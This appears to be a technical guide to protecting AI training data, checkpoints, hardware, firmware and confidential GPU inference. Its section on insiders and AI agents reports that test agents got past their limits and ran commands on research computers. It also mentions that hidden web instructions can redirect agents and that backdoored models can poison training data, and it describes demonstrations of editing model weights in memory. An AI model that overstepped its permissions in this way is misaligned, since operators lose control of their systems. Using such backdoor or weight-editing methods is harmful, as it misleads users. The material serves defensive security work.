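No check can rule out every problem in a dataset, so a developer needs to know exactly what went into each model. The first step is to create a provenance record for each item as it arrives, listing its source address, supplier, date and a hash of the original file. The NSA guidance recommends keeping these records in a signed ledger that people can add to but not edit, so that no single person can alter the history unnoticed.

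If a dataset is a list of web addresses, its curator can publish a hash for each item, and the developer can discard any download that doesn't match, which defeats the expired-domain attack. Hashes don't work for newly crawled pages, because there is no earlier approved version to compare them with. For those pages, the guidance suggests looking for agreement between sources, for example by trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites.

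The second step is to restrict and log changes. Original files belong in storage that ordinary accounts can read but not write to. When someone crops an image or corrects a label, the result should become a new entry, with a note of what changed and who changed it.

The developer then hashes and signs the finished dataset, and the training job checks the hash and signature before starting. The NSA guidance says to abort the run and audit the whole database if the check fails. Someone who can both edit and sign the data could get past this check, so different people should hold those two permissions.

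The training code needs similar care. A typical project depends on many packages written by outsiders, and each one runs with the same access to data and weights as the training job. In December 2022, people who installed a test version of PyTorch, a widely used AI library, received a malicious package with the same name as one of PyTorch's components. It copied files from their machines, including login keys. Developers can reduce this risk by pinning each dependency, which means recording its exact version and hash so that the installer refuses anything else. Pinning also keeps old flaws in place, so somebody has to review and update the list.

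### Isolating the cluster

The computers' firmware also needs its own checks. In May 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (SP 800-234), which gives guidance for large shared computing systems, including those that train AI models. It adapts 60 existing security controls to machines where speed is essential. Private companies can follow it voluntarily.

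Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) set out the detailed controls in the public draft, which divides a system into four zones:

- Users log in through the access zone, with more than one proof of identity.
- The management zone is for administrators only, and they reach it by a route that doesn't overlap with the users' routes.
- In the computing zone, users can reach only the machines that the scheduler, a program that allots machines to jobs, has assigned to them. Operators clear user data from each accelerator before the next user gets it.
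- Only administrators can log in to the servers in the data storage zone. Users read and write their files through a file system.

With this arrangement, someone who steals a researcher's login can reach that researcher's files but can't log in to the storage servers or take over the scheduler.

The draft relaxes several security requirements for the sake of speed. It accepts that encrypting traffic inside the system may be impractical and suggests private networks instead. Its integrity control covers system software and firmware but excludes files that users manage, which on a training cluster can include the datasets, training code and checkpoints. It also gives the computing and storage zones the lowest priority for logging, although that is where someone would edit a dataset. A developer can fill these gaps with signed hashes and with detailed logs for the few directories that matter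 most.

Safety-critical projects have another reason to go beyond the overlay, because it starts from NIST's "moderate" baseline. US federal rules define moderate impact as harm that doesn't involve loss of life or life-threatening injury, so a cluster that trains a car's driving model belongs in the high category. The draft invites operators to add controls and says that systems shared by separate customers may need their own overlay.

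### Protecting checkpoints and linking them to their inputs

A thief who can't reach the final weights may settle for a checkpoint from the last week of training. An attacker who replaces a checkpoint can also change the model without altering the training data, so every dataset will still match its hash.

To resume properly after a crash, a training job needs its optimiser state as well as the weights. The optimiser state is a set of running averages that the training algorithm uses to calculate how far to adjust each weight. The common Adam method keeps two averages per weight. For a model with 32 billion weights, the averages take up 256 gigabytes at four bytes each, four times the 64 gigabytes that the weights take up at two bytes each. Damaged optimiser state can send the next adjustments in the wrong direction even if the weights are intact.

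A training job should hash the weights and the optimiser state as it saves them, and check both against the hashes before resuming. The hashes should be somewhere the job's ordinary account can't overwrite them. Like released model files, some checkpoint formats can run code when someone opens them. Guo and colleagues note that these systems usually have temporary "scratch" storage that operators deliberately don't back up. A developer who keeps the only good checkpoint there could lose weeks of work to one deletion.

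The last step is to create a signed record for each model. It should list the starting checkpoint, the code, the pinned packages, the settings, the version of every dataset and the order in which training used the data. If the model learned from another model's outputs, the record should include that other model too.

### Insiders and AI agents

An insider can get around many of these controls. An engineer who adds data after the filtering stage avoids the filter. One who can edit the data-loading program can change what the model trains on while every stored file still matches its hash. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

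The main remedy is to divide permissions so that nobody can make an important change alone. A second person should approve changes to datasets, the loading program and the settings of a large run. Guo and colleagues add that administrators should do everyday work from a separate account without administrator privileges, which limits the damage from a mistake or a stolen password.

AI agents now need the same treatment. A developer may let an agent clean data, write training code and start jobs, with credentials that give it access to the same files as an engineer. Instructions hidden in a web page can sometimes redirect an agent, and an agent whose model has a backdoor could tamper with the next model's training data. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past their intended limits and ran commands on the company's own research computers.

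Each agent should have its own identity, so that the logs record which one acted, and its credentials should expire when the task ends. An agent shouldn't be able to overwrite original data, sign a dataset or edit its own logs. Human approval helps only if the reviewer can keep up. An engineer who gets 500 requests a day will approve most of them unread, so it makes sense to require approval only for changes that could affect a model's training.

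### Tracing a poisoned dataset

Suppose a company trains a base model for driving in two stages. The first takes 30 days and uses the company's own recordings. The second takes 10 days and adds a purchased dataset of unusual road scenes. The company then fine-tunes the base model into three releases. Months later, an investigator finds that the purchased dataset contains mislabelled images of stop signs with yellow stickers.

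| Release | Starting point | Fine-tuning data | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| City car | Checkpoint from day 30 | Own recordings | Keep in service |
| Motorway car | Finished base model | Own recordings | Withdraw and retrain |
| Delivery van | Checkpoint from day 30 | Own recordings, plus labels produced by the motorway model | Suspend and retrain without those labels |

The van is the least obvious case. Its model wasn't trained on the purchased dataset, but it learned from a model that was, so the backdoor may have carried over. The company can now test the van's model with yellow stickers. A failure would confirm the backdoor, but a pass wouldn't rule one out, because the same seller may have planted other triggers. A pass might be enough to keep a film recommender running, but a van drives in traffic, so the company should suspend the model until it has retrained it.

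The company can verify the hash of the motorway model's day-30 checkpoint and repeat only the second stage of training, which takes 10 days instead of 40. Fine-tuning the model on more clean data would be quicker than retraining it, but unreliable, because backdoors have survived clean post-training. Without the records, the company would have to treat all three releases as suspect and start again from the beginning. It would also have to do so if it had mixed the purchased scenes into the first stage at random, because nearly every checkpoint would then have learned from them.

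The company can trace only as far as its own records go. If the base model came from another developer, the company would depend on that developer's records. The NSA guidance advises buyers to consider requiring formal certification that a dataset or model is free of known compromised data. Because that certification covers only known problems, a supplier could honestly have certified the road scenes until the investigator found the stickers.

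## Checking that hardware and firmware are genuine

The hash and signature checks described so far are programs, and an attacker may have gained access to the computer that runs them. Firmware starts before the operating system and can alter whatever loads after it, including the program that compares hashes. The firmware therefore needs checking too, as does whatever checks it. This chain of checks has to end at something that every user of the chip trusts without verification. That component is called the root of trust, and nobody can change it after manufacture.

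### Secure boot

When a chip gets power, its processor starts with code in boot ROM, a small memory whose contents the factory fixes permanently in the silicon. Next to it are fuses, tiny links that the manufacturer can blow once and never restore. The manufacturer uses them to record the hash of a public key. A hash takes up 256 bits however long the key is, so this needs fewer fuses than storing the key itself. Secure boot then works like this:

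1. The ROM code reads the first stage of the firmware from flash memory, along with a public key and a signature.
2. It hashes the public key and compares the result with the fuses. An attacker who supplies a different key fails here.
3. It uses the key to check the signature on the firmware. If the check fails, the chip stops or tries a recovery copy.
4. The first stage starts running and checks the second stage in the same way. The second stage checks the operating system, which checks the drivers and the accelerator's firmware.

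The chain of trust can end with the model itself. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Accelerator Blades For Datacenter AI/ML Workloads* describes a root of trust that reads an encrypted model from flash, decrypts it, hashes it and verifies the signature. It loads the model into the accelerator only if the hashes match. It also periodically hashes parts of memory that should never change, to catch tampering after start-up. The article promotes products from Rambus, which sells roots of trust.

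Secure boot checks who signed the code, but not whether the code is safe. If a manufacturer signs firmware with a serious flaw and later fixes it, the flawed version still has a valid signature, so an attacker can reinstall it.

Rollback protection prevents attackers from reinstalling old firmware with known flaws. Each release carries a security version number, and the chip refuses any release whose number is below a minimum recorded in fuses. Each increase in the minimum permanently uses up a fuse, so a chip with 64 fuses for this purpose could handle four security releases a year for 16 years. After an increase, the operator can't return to the old version if the new one turns out to be faulty. Manufacturers may therefore wait a few weeks before raising the minimum, and attackers can still exploit the old flaw during that time.

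### Measured boot

Secure boot makes a decision at each stage but needn't leave any record of what ran. Measured boot keeps one. Before starting a component, the running stage hashes it and adds the hash to a special register:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. Software can change the register only by extending it in this way, and the register returns to zero only when the machine restarts. The final value therefore depends on every component and the order in which they loaded.

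If an attacker replaces the second of three components, the malicious component can falsify the measurement of the third, but it can't hide its own presence, because the first component measured it before starting it. It also can't restore the register to the expected value afterwards, because that would require finding an input that produces a chosen hash.

Legitimate updates change the final value too. If a server has ten components and each has three approved versions, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, acceptable final values. So the machine also keeps a log of the individual hashes. Whoever checks the machine can repeat the calculation from the log, confirm that the result matches the register, and then look up each component's hash in a list of only 30 approved hashes.

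### Attestation

A record stored on a machine is of little use to someone who doesn't trust that machine. Attestation lets them check the record remotely. For example, a company might want to run a secret model on a rented server while keeping the model's decryption key on its own key server.

1. The key server sends a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before.
2. The rented server's root of trust combines the challenge with the boot measurements.
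3. It signs the combination with a private key that should never leave the chip.
4. The key server checks the signature and then the certificate chain. The chip's certificate carries the signature of a manufacturing authority, whose own certificate leads back to the chip maker's root key. The key server also checks whether the maker has revoked any of these certificates.
5. It confirms that the challenge is the one it sent and compares the measurements with the expected values.
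6. If everything matches, it sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection.

The fresh challenge prevents an attacker from recording a good report on Monday, altering the firmware on Tuesday and sending the old report again.

*Why Hardware-Attested Credentials for AI Infrastructure* (2026) applies the same reasoning to passwords and login keys. Ordinary login systems verify the user but not the server, so malware in the server's operating system can capture a valid credential. The article recommends checking the server before any credential reaches it. It also recommends running the check on separate hardware, because malware can falsify a computer's reports about itself. Its example is NVIDIA's BlueField, a network card with its own processor. BlueField supports SPDM, a standard protocol that components use to request measurements from each other, and DICE, in which a chip derives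 its keys from a built-in secret and the hash of the first firmware it loads. Altered firmware therefore gets different keys, for which no valid certificate exists.

A passing report means that a chip with a certified key measured approved software at start-up. It doesn't show whether that software has flaws or what happened to the machine later. It is also weaker evidence if someone has extracted the signing key from a chip, which researchers have done by physical attack.

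### Relayed reports

Step 6 depends on the encrypted connection ending at the same machine that signed the report. In 2026 a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that the connection may end at a different machine. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), the flaw is in attested TLS, which adds attestation to the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. An attacker can divert a connection to a compromised machine while the customer checks a valid report from a legitimate one. A fresh challenge doesn't help, because the attacker can relay it to the legitimate machine and return the answer. If the customer is a key server, the attacker may receive the key to the model.

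The natural defence is binding, which means including in the signed report something specific to the connection. Sardar's team tested seven ways of binding, and none prevented relaying. The weakness affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast, and a vulnerability record, CVE-2026-33697, has a high severity rating.

One repair is to check the server's identity as well as its software, for example against a list of chips the operator has registered. The operator can then no longer move a job to just any spare machine, and the customer has to trust whoever keeps the list. Another proposal is to request the report after the connection is up and to include a value that both ends calculate from the connection's secret keys. After seven failures, any new binding needs a proof before people rely on it. The SEAT working group at the Internet Engineering Task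 Force, which writes internet standards, is using formal verification, which checks a protocol mathematically against everything a defined attacker could do. None of these repairs removes the need to trust the chip's manufacturer, which SC Media describes as the core remaining issue.

### The computer that manages the server

Most data-centre servers contain a second, much smaller computer called a baseboard management controller (BMC). It has its own processor, firmware and network connection, and it runs whenever the server is plugged in, even if the server is off. Administrators use it to remotely restart crashed machines, update firmware, change start-up settings and view the server's screen. An intruder who takes over a BMC can do all of this, and security software on the server will probably not detect it.

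NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports an audit of widely used BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI). The researchers had no source code, so they reverse-engineered the firmware. They found 18 vulnerabilities and built nine working exploits.

Several of the flaws were elementary. The login code compared usernames one character at a time and stopped at the first mismatch, so the response time revealed how many characters were right. The firmware encrypted its stored passwords but kept the keys beside them. Another flaw let an attacker run code before logging in, and it was easier to exploit because the firmware lacked standard protections against memory errors.

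The team then used the BMC's remote screen and keyboard to change the server's start-up options and got control of its operating system without a password. They also wrote directly to the flash chip that holds the server's firmware settings and switched off Secure Boot, the version of secure boot used on PCs and servers.

They didn't have to forge a signature to do this, because they could change the setting that made the server check signatures. A designer can prevent that by putting the setting in fuses. Measured boot also helps, since servers normally record whether Secure Boot is on, and a remote checker would detect the change.

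An attack can also start on the server and go through the BMC. Vulners' *CVE-2022-42275* describes a flaw in older firmware for NVIDIA's DGX AI servers. Software on the server could use the BMC, without logging in, to write to the server's flash and bypass secure boot.

AMI patched the flaws that NVIDIA reported, but attackers have exploited a similar one. The security company Eclypsium disclosed that flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in March 2025. It let anyone who could reach the management interface of an affected AMI controller bypass the login, and it received the maximum severity score of 10. In June 2025 it became the first BMC flaw on the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

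Malicious changes to a BMC's firmware can also remain after the server passes to another customer. In 2019 Eclypsium rented a whole server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to the BMC firmware and returned the server. When the researchers rented the same machine again, the change was still there. A malicious customer could have left a backdoor for the next one. Cloud operators can prevent this by reinstalling the BMC's firmware between customers, ideally from hardware that the BMC doesn't control.

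NVIDIA advises operators to keep BMCs on an isolated network, never expose them to the internet, install updates promptly, and log changes to their firmware and settings. It also advises buyers to demand basic memory protections from suppliers. Isolation is the most urgent of these measures because it helps even against undiscovered flaws.

### Changing a model after it passes every check

In October 2026 Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstrated that someone who controls a server can alter the model running on it. 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, reports that the researchers remotely changed a model's weights to raise the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. An altered model also advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care immediately. Eclypsium said such an attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing.

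An attacker can edit a model in memory after a server has verified its signature and loaded it correctly, without changing the file on disk. The main access assumption in Eclypsium's report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), is that the attacker controls a "sufficiently privileged component" of the machine. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, lists possible components, including firmware, memory controllers, management processors and connected devices. The easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers. Eclypsium also warns that a subtle change could make a coding model recommend insecure code, which would be harder to spot than bad medical advice.

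The demonstration starts after a serious break-in has succeeded, so it shows the consequences of a break-in, not its likelihood. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of these scenarios and that strong memory protections block this route. Eclypsium sells products that check firmware and hardware, so it benefits when customers worry about them. But Garland (2026), in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, confirms that NVIDIA took part in the research, even though it reflects poorly on NVIDIA's own platform. Two independent hardware security experts also endorsed the findings.

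An attacker may need less than firmware access. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, tested an attack in which a malicious Python module rewrote a model's weights in GPU memory. Such a module could arrive like the bad PyTorch package of 2022. Their method, rank-one model editing, changes a matrix of weights W to

W′ = W + uvᵀ

where u and v are single columns of numbers. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the attacker needs only 8,192 numbers to alter nearly 17 million weights, and can choose them to change what the model outputs about one subject while leaving most other answers alone. Stojaczyk and Tinoco work for Stealthium, which sells a sensor that traces each GPU operation to the code that requested it. Both demonstrations come from companies with something to sell, but the mechanism is simple: programs that can write to a model's memory can change the model.

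Attestation at start-up would miss either attack if the intruder arrived later. Repeating the measurements shortens the time that changes can go unchecked. Hashing 64 gigabytes of weights at 2 gigabytes per second takes 32 seconds, so an operator could check them every few minutes. An attacker could still alter the weights for one request and restore them before the next check, or tamper with the program that does the hashing. Preventing most software on the host from writing to the weights at all is a better defense.

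Software can also misuse an accelerator without changing the weights. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) assumes secure boot is in place and examines what approved software can do afterwards. On the small chips it studies, the processor starts a matrix multiplication by writing 12 values to the accelerator, including the addresses for the weights and the result. The accelerator accepts each value separately and runs with whatever values it has when the start signal arrives, so one wrong address can send a result to the wrong place.

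El-Hadedy's remedy is a hardware gate between the processor and the accelerator. A separate board approves each complete job, encrypts it with a key that the processor's software doesn't have and adds a sequence number. The gate checks the whole job before passing any of it on, and rejects jobs with old or repeated numbers. In El-Hadedy's test on a chip running a language model, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 changed or resent ones. It adds about ten microseconds to each job, or around two milliseconds to one pass through the model, which takes 210 jobs.

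The gate controls where the accelerator reads the weights from, but not what is stored there, so it would not have stopped Eclypsium's edits. It also depends on the separate board approving the right jobs.

### Counterfeits and hardware trojans

All these checks rely on the chip being what its maker designed. Osborne (2026), in *AI’s hidden attack surface*, reports that counterfeit chips are entering global distribution channels. A counterfeit may be a copy or a relabeled used part. Attestation should expose a copy, because the copy lacks a private key that the real manufacturer has certified. It won't expose a genuine used chip sold as new unless the buyer can compare the chip's serial number with the maker's records.

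Hardware trojans, which are hidden circuits, are harder to find. Someone could add one in a purchased design block, at the factory or during packaging. A trojan in a genuine chip can leave the firmware and the signing key intact, so the chip still produces a valid attestation report.

Functional testing is unlikely to set the trojan off. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit value, a tester who tries a billion values a second for a year will cover about 0.17% of the possibilities. Inspectors therefore look for the trojan circuit itself, but each method of finding it has limits.

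| Method | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray of boards and packages | Added, missing or substituted parts | Small changes inside a chip |
| Attestation | Copies without a certified key; altered firmware | Trojans in genuine chips |
| Comparing power use with a trusted chip | Extra circuits large enough to stand out from normal variation | Small dormant circuits; trojans that the trusted chip also contains |
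| Removing a chip's layers and photographing them | Differences from the design files | Trojans already in the design; changes in chips left intact |

Of these methods, comparing microscope images of a chip with its design files gives the strongest evidence. In 2023, researchers in Bochum, Germany, tried it on four chips with features between 90 and 28 nanometres wide. Colleagues had secretly altered the design files, and the researchers found 37 of the 40 differences. They also had about 500 false alarms among some 1.5 million circuit cells, few enough to check by hand. Leading AI accelerators have much finer features and many billions of transistors, so inspecting one would take far more work.

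The method also destroys the chip, so buyers can only test a sample. If 1% of the chips in a large delivery contain a trojan, a buyer has to destroy 299 chips for a 95% chance of including a bad one. If an attacker altered a single chip in a delivery of 10,000, the same sample would include it only about 3% of the time. Sampling therefore helps detect tampering at the factory, which would affect a whole batch, but does very little to detect tampering by someone who intercepts one customer's order. Sealed packaging and direct delivery protect better against interception. For trojans in the design, the buyer has to rely on verification before manufacture.

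### A vehicle chip with a permanent key

Even a chip with no flaws can still be in use after its cryptography stops being secure. Suppose a company builds cars around a driving chip from 2027 to 2032, and each car lasts 15 years. The last cars will be in use until 2047, so the chip's signing key has to stay safe for 20 years. The boot ROM supports only one signature method, ECDSA with the P-256 curve, and the fuses hold the hash of one public key.

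At the illustrative 1% yearly chance of theft used earlier, the chance that the key is stolen at some point in those 20 years is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The company can't make the chips reject a stolen key. An update could add a second signature check before a car accepts new firmware, which would block the normal update route. But an intruder who found another way to write to the flash could still install firmware that the ROM would accept. A full repair means replacing the chips, which at an assumed $400 per car would cost $400 million for a million cars.

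A chip can hold reserve keys in case one is stolen. Four key hashes take up only 1,024 fuses, and another four fuses can mark individual keys as revoked. The company signs with one key and stores the others offline in separate places. The command to revoke a key should require a signature from a different key. Otherwise, a thief could use the stolen key to revoke the good ones.

Reserve keys protect against theft of a signing key but not against a broken signature algorithm. If an attacker can calculate a private key from a P-256 public key, each reserve key becomes useless as soon as the company publishes firmware signed with it, because the firmware includes the public key.

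### Moving to post-quantum signatures

Until recently, quantum computing was the main reason to expect such a break. A large enough quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems behind elliptic curves and RSA, the other common signature method. Post-quantum algorithms use different problems, which should be hard for both quantum and ordinary computers to solve.

On 2 December 2026, the NSA urged those who run the US government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). In a separate statement with two other agencies, it said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some systems in current use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly confirmed that each had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They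 said the findings don't affect the US post-quantum standards, and brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Neither statement names the weakened algorithms. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) infers from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. Valsorda thinks RSA and the larger curve P-384 might serve as a stopgap. This is an expert's interpretation of the advisory, not an NSA disclosure, but a company about to fuse P-256 into a million cars should take it seriously.

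Valsorda now thinks organisations should already be switching their signatures as well as their encryption. Signatures seemed less urgent because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them in ten years, whereas a signature only has to resist forgery while somebody still relies on it. Most organisations could therefore plan to switch their signatures later. That was never an option for a key in fuses, because the choice is final when the chip leaves the factory.

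The new methods also carry some risk. The main post-quantum signature standard, ML-DSA, relies on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers have studied for less time than RSA. Anthropic published new results on lattices days before the joint statement. NIST (2026) assessed them and said on 3 December that it remains confident in its standards. Valsorda finds the results somewhat reassuring, because AI laboratories have evidently been attacking these algorithms and found nothing better.

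The size of ML-DSA keys and signatures isn't much of an obstacle for firmware. At the highest security level, a public key and signature together take up about 7 kilobytes, compared with 128 bytes for P-256, but the firmware they protect is often many megabytes. The fuses needn't grow either, because they store only a hash. The boot ROM is harder because it has to contain the checking code, which is new and fairly complicated. A mistake in that code would be as permanent as the key.

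A more conservative choice is a hash-based signature such as LMS, whose security depends only on a sound hash function. But each signature uses up a one-time key, and anyone who sees the same key used twice may be able to forge signatures. Keeping track of used keys would be hard on a busy web server. The car company would need only about 80 signatures for four releases a year over 20 years, and a small LMS key provides 1,024.

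The 2027 chip should therefore require two signatures on its first stage of firmware, one hash-based and one using an established method such as P-384. A forger would have to defeat both, so the cars would stay protected if an unexpected mathematical advance broke one of them. The company should store the two signing keys separately, because a thief who took both could sign firmware without breaking either method.

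Attestation also needs post-quantum signatures, because it relies on signed certificates. Intel's attestation reports have relied on P-256 signatures and AMD's on P-384. An attacker who could forge these signatures could make a nonexistent server appear trustworthy and request a model's decryption key. A key server can add post-quantum checks in software, but the chips being attested can produce only the types of signature that their hardware and firmware support.

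## Keeping weights and data secret while the processor uses them

After a key server checks an attestation report and releases a model's decryption key, the rented machine has to decrypt the weights. From then on, the weights, the users' prompts and the model's answers all exist on the machine as plaintext (readable data). Confidential computing tries to keep this plaintext inside a TEE, where the machine's operator can't read it.

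In principle, a computer could use homomorphic encryption to calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer, without decrypting anything. But *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) puts the slowdown at up to 10,000 times, at which a one-second answer would take almost three hours. Homomorphic encryption also doesn't detect tampering. TEEs are far faster because they let the processor work on plaintext, and they are designed to keep everyone else out.

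### The confidential virtual machine

Cloud providers usually divide a server into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. The hypervisor, the program that creates and controls them, can ordinarily read all their memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP prevent this by giving each confidential virtual machine its own temporary encryption key. A circuit in the processor encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back, so the data is unencrypted only inside the processor.

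The customer still has to trust everything inside the virtual machine, including a whole operating system. Intel's older SGX protects a single program, so there is less code to trust, but Chrapek and colleagues found TDX considerably easier to use with complex software.

Disks, network cards and GPUs sit outside this boundary and can't read the virtual machine's private memory. To send them data, the virtual machine encrypts it and places it in a staging buffer, which is ordinary memory that both sides can reach. A disk can store the data encrypted, but a GPU has to decrypt it before computing with it, so the GPU needs keys and a protected area of its own.

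### Extending the protection to the GPU

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The company publishes only overviews of the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, therefore reconstructed it by intercepting messages between the drivers and an H100 and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents. The GPU can't provide the protection alone, because a confidential virtual machine has to control it. Four kinds of component inside the GPU do most of the work:

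- The Foundation Security Processor starts early and checks the signatures on the firmware that loads after it.
- The GPU System Processor manages the GPU and agrees a shared secret with the driver in the virtual machine.
- The Secure Processor, called SEC2, checks signed commands and erases memory that a job no longer needs.
- Copy engines move bulk data such as weights and prompts, decrypting it on arrival and encrypting it on departure.

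The virtual machine and the GPU derive all their session keys from the shared secret. An H100 uses 44 keys: six for the GPU System Processor, six for SEC2 and 32 for the eight copy engines. Each copy engine has four keys, one for each direction of data transfer for ordinary programs and one for each direction for the operating system kernel. Each channel also counts its messages and uses the count in the encryption. If an attacker records a message and resends it, the count no longer matches and the integrity check fails.

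Most of the GPU's memory becomes a "compute protected region". A firewall stops the host from reading or writing this region over PCIe, the link between the main processor and the GPU. That should stop an intruder on the host from editing a loaded model the way Eclypsium and NVIDIA did in their demonstration. The firewall wouldn't stop the malicious Python module that Stojaczyk and Tinoco tested if a customer installed it inside the virtual machine, because the GPU would treat the module's commands as the customer's own.

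### What outsiders cannot check

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by trying to read every control register that the host can address, about 4.2 million locations. Turning on confidential computing cut the share of reads that returned a non-zero value from 7.94% to 0.02%. That still left 1,042 locations, and NVIDIA hasn't documented what most registers do.

The team also found that some traffic is unencrypted. When the driver sends a command to the GPU System Processor, it encrypts the command but not the header or the pointers that show which command comes next. An attacker on the host can therefore watch the GPU's activity and may be able to reorder, repeat or skip commands. SEC2 can decrypt but can't encrypt, so an attacker could tamper with the signal that it has finished erasing memory. None of this exposed weights or prompts, and the team reported its findings to NVIDIA.

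The biggest gap is in verifying CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, which moves the weights and user data. Its main parts are closed-source, so although Gu and colleagues could see which keys it requested, they couldn't confirm that it encrypts everything it should. Customers therefore have to trust NVIDIA to protect the most sensitive data path.

### Hopper and Blackwell

Large models run on several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between them. Hopper GPUs leave this traffic unencrypted for speed, even when confidential computing is on. Someone who could tap the links or switches inside the server could read or alter it. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink. Both generations still use staging buffers to reach the main processor, according to driver release notes that Gu and colleagues cite. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA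 are working on a replacement that would let a trusted GPU access a virtual machine's private memory directly.

Accounts differ on whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted, but it is fairly clear that Hopper's is not. Chrapek and colleagues state that the H100 does not encrypt its memory, and Gu and colleagues write that code and data must be in plaintext there while the GPU uses them. The memory is instead protected physically, because it sits in the same sealed package as the processor, and opening the package to probe it would probably destroy the chip.

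Chrapek and colleagues report that the Blackwell B100 adds memory encryption, but they had no B100 to test. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, also write that data stays encrypted in GPU memory, but their list of what Blackwell encrypts includes only PCIe transfers, commands and NVLink. Their tests found almost no slowdown in the GPU's calculations, which is consistent with either no memory encryption or very fast memory encryption. Until someone settles the question, a careful designer should assume that both generations hold plaintext in GPU memory.

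### One request from question to answer

Suppose a hospital wants a secret model to summarise a patient's notes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a reference design for such a service. (Pattern Labs is a security company that later renamed itself Irregular.) Combined with NVIDIA's GPUs, the design works like this:

1. The hospital's software checks the service's attestation report, which contains a public key created inside the TEE. It uses that key to encrypt the notes so that only the TEE can read them.
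2. The provider's ordinary servers pass the encrypted notes to the right machine.
3. A program in the confidential virtual machine decrypts the notes and splits them into tokens. It encrypts the tokens again with a GPU session key and puts them in a staging buffer.
4. A copy engine fetches the tokens over PCIe and decrypts them into the GPU's protected region.
5. The GPU generates the summary one token at a time. Each token returns to the virtual machine by the same route, and the virtual machine encrypts the summary for the hospital.

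The weights come from storage in encrypted form. The virtual machine decrypts them, sends them to the GPU in the same way as the notes, and normally leaves them there for later requests.

| Place | Patient's notes | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's computer | Plaintext | Absent |
| Network and provider's ordinary servers | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Main processor, inside the virtual machine | Plaintext | Plaintext during loading |
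| Server's memory chips | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Staging buffer and PCIe | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU | Plaintext | Plaintext |
| NVLink | Hopper: plaintext; Blackwell: encrypted | Normally absent |

Some services decrypt the request on the provider's ordinary servers before passing it to the TEE. The TEE can still protect the weights, but the provider can read the patient's notes. A hospital comparing services marketed as confidential should therefore ask where each one decrypts requests.

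The program in the virtual machine handles both the weights and the data, so a flaw in it could leak both. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting all parties inspect its source code and making the build reproducible, so that each party can compile the code and get an identical program. When developers find a flaw, they also have to withdraw the old version's permission to receive keys, for the same reason that chips refuse outdated firmware.

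Keeping the weights' decryption key in a cloud provider's own key service is most convenient, but an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account can edit the service's rules and authorise themselves to use the key. RAND's SL4 and SL5 require the key to be created inside the TEE and stay there.

Even a perfect TEE can't guarantee that the service will run or that its answers will be right. The operator can switch off the server at any time, and Gu and colleagues note that confidential computing doesn't address availability. A model with a backdoor behaves the same inside a TEE as outside it. If the summary omits a drug allergy, the attestation report will still be valid. A hospital that depends on the service needs a way to work without it and a separate way to check its answers.

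### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor with an interest in showing that confidential computing adds little overhead. But their method is sound. They ran each workload twice on one server with eight B200 GPUs, using the same disks and models, and changed only whether confidential computing was on.

| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, with patched software | Under 1% |
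| Inference on four GPUs, long answers | 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, answers of 256 tokens | 14% |
| Inference on one GPU, with unpatched software | 34–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 10–13% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 24% |

Asad and Grunseid put the overhead for well-configured inference at about 1–3%. That is fair for favourable cases, but the overhead could be several times higher for a service that gives short answers. The "under 1%" figure comes from one series of tests. Another series, which used the same patched software with prompts and answers of various lengths, had a median overhead of 1.2% and a worst case of 6.5%. Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich measured 4–8% on a rented H100.

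The penalties of 30–40% are avoidable. Serving software normally copies each new token back to the main processor while the GPU starts on the next one. With confidential computing on, the unpatched software had to wait for each copy to finish, and GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57% in the busiest test. Moving the copying to a separate thread removed nearly all the loss.

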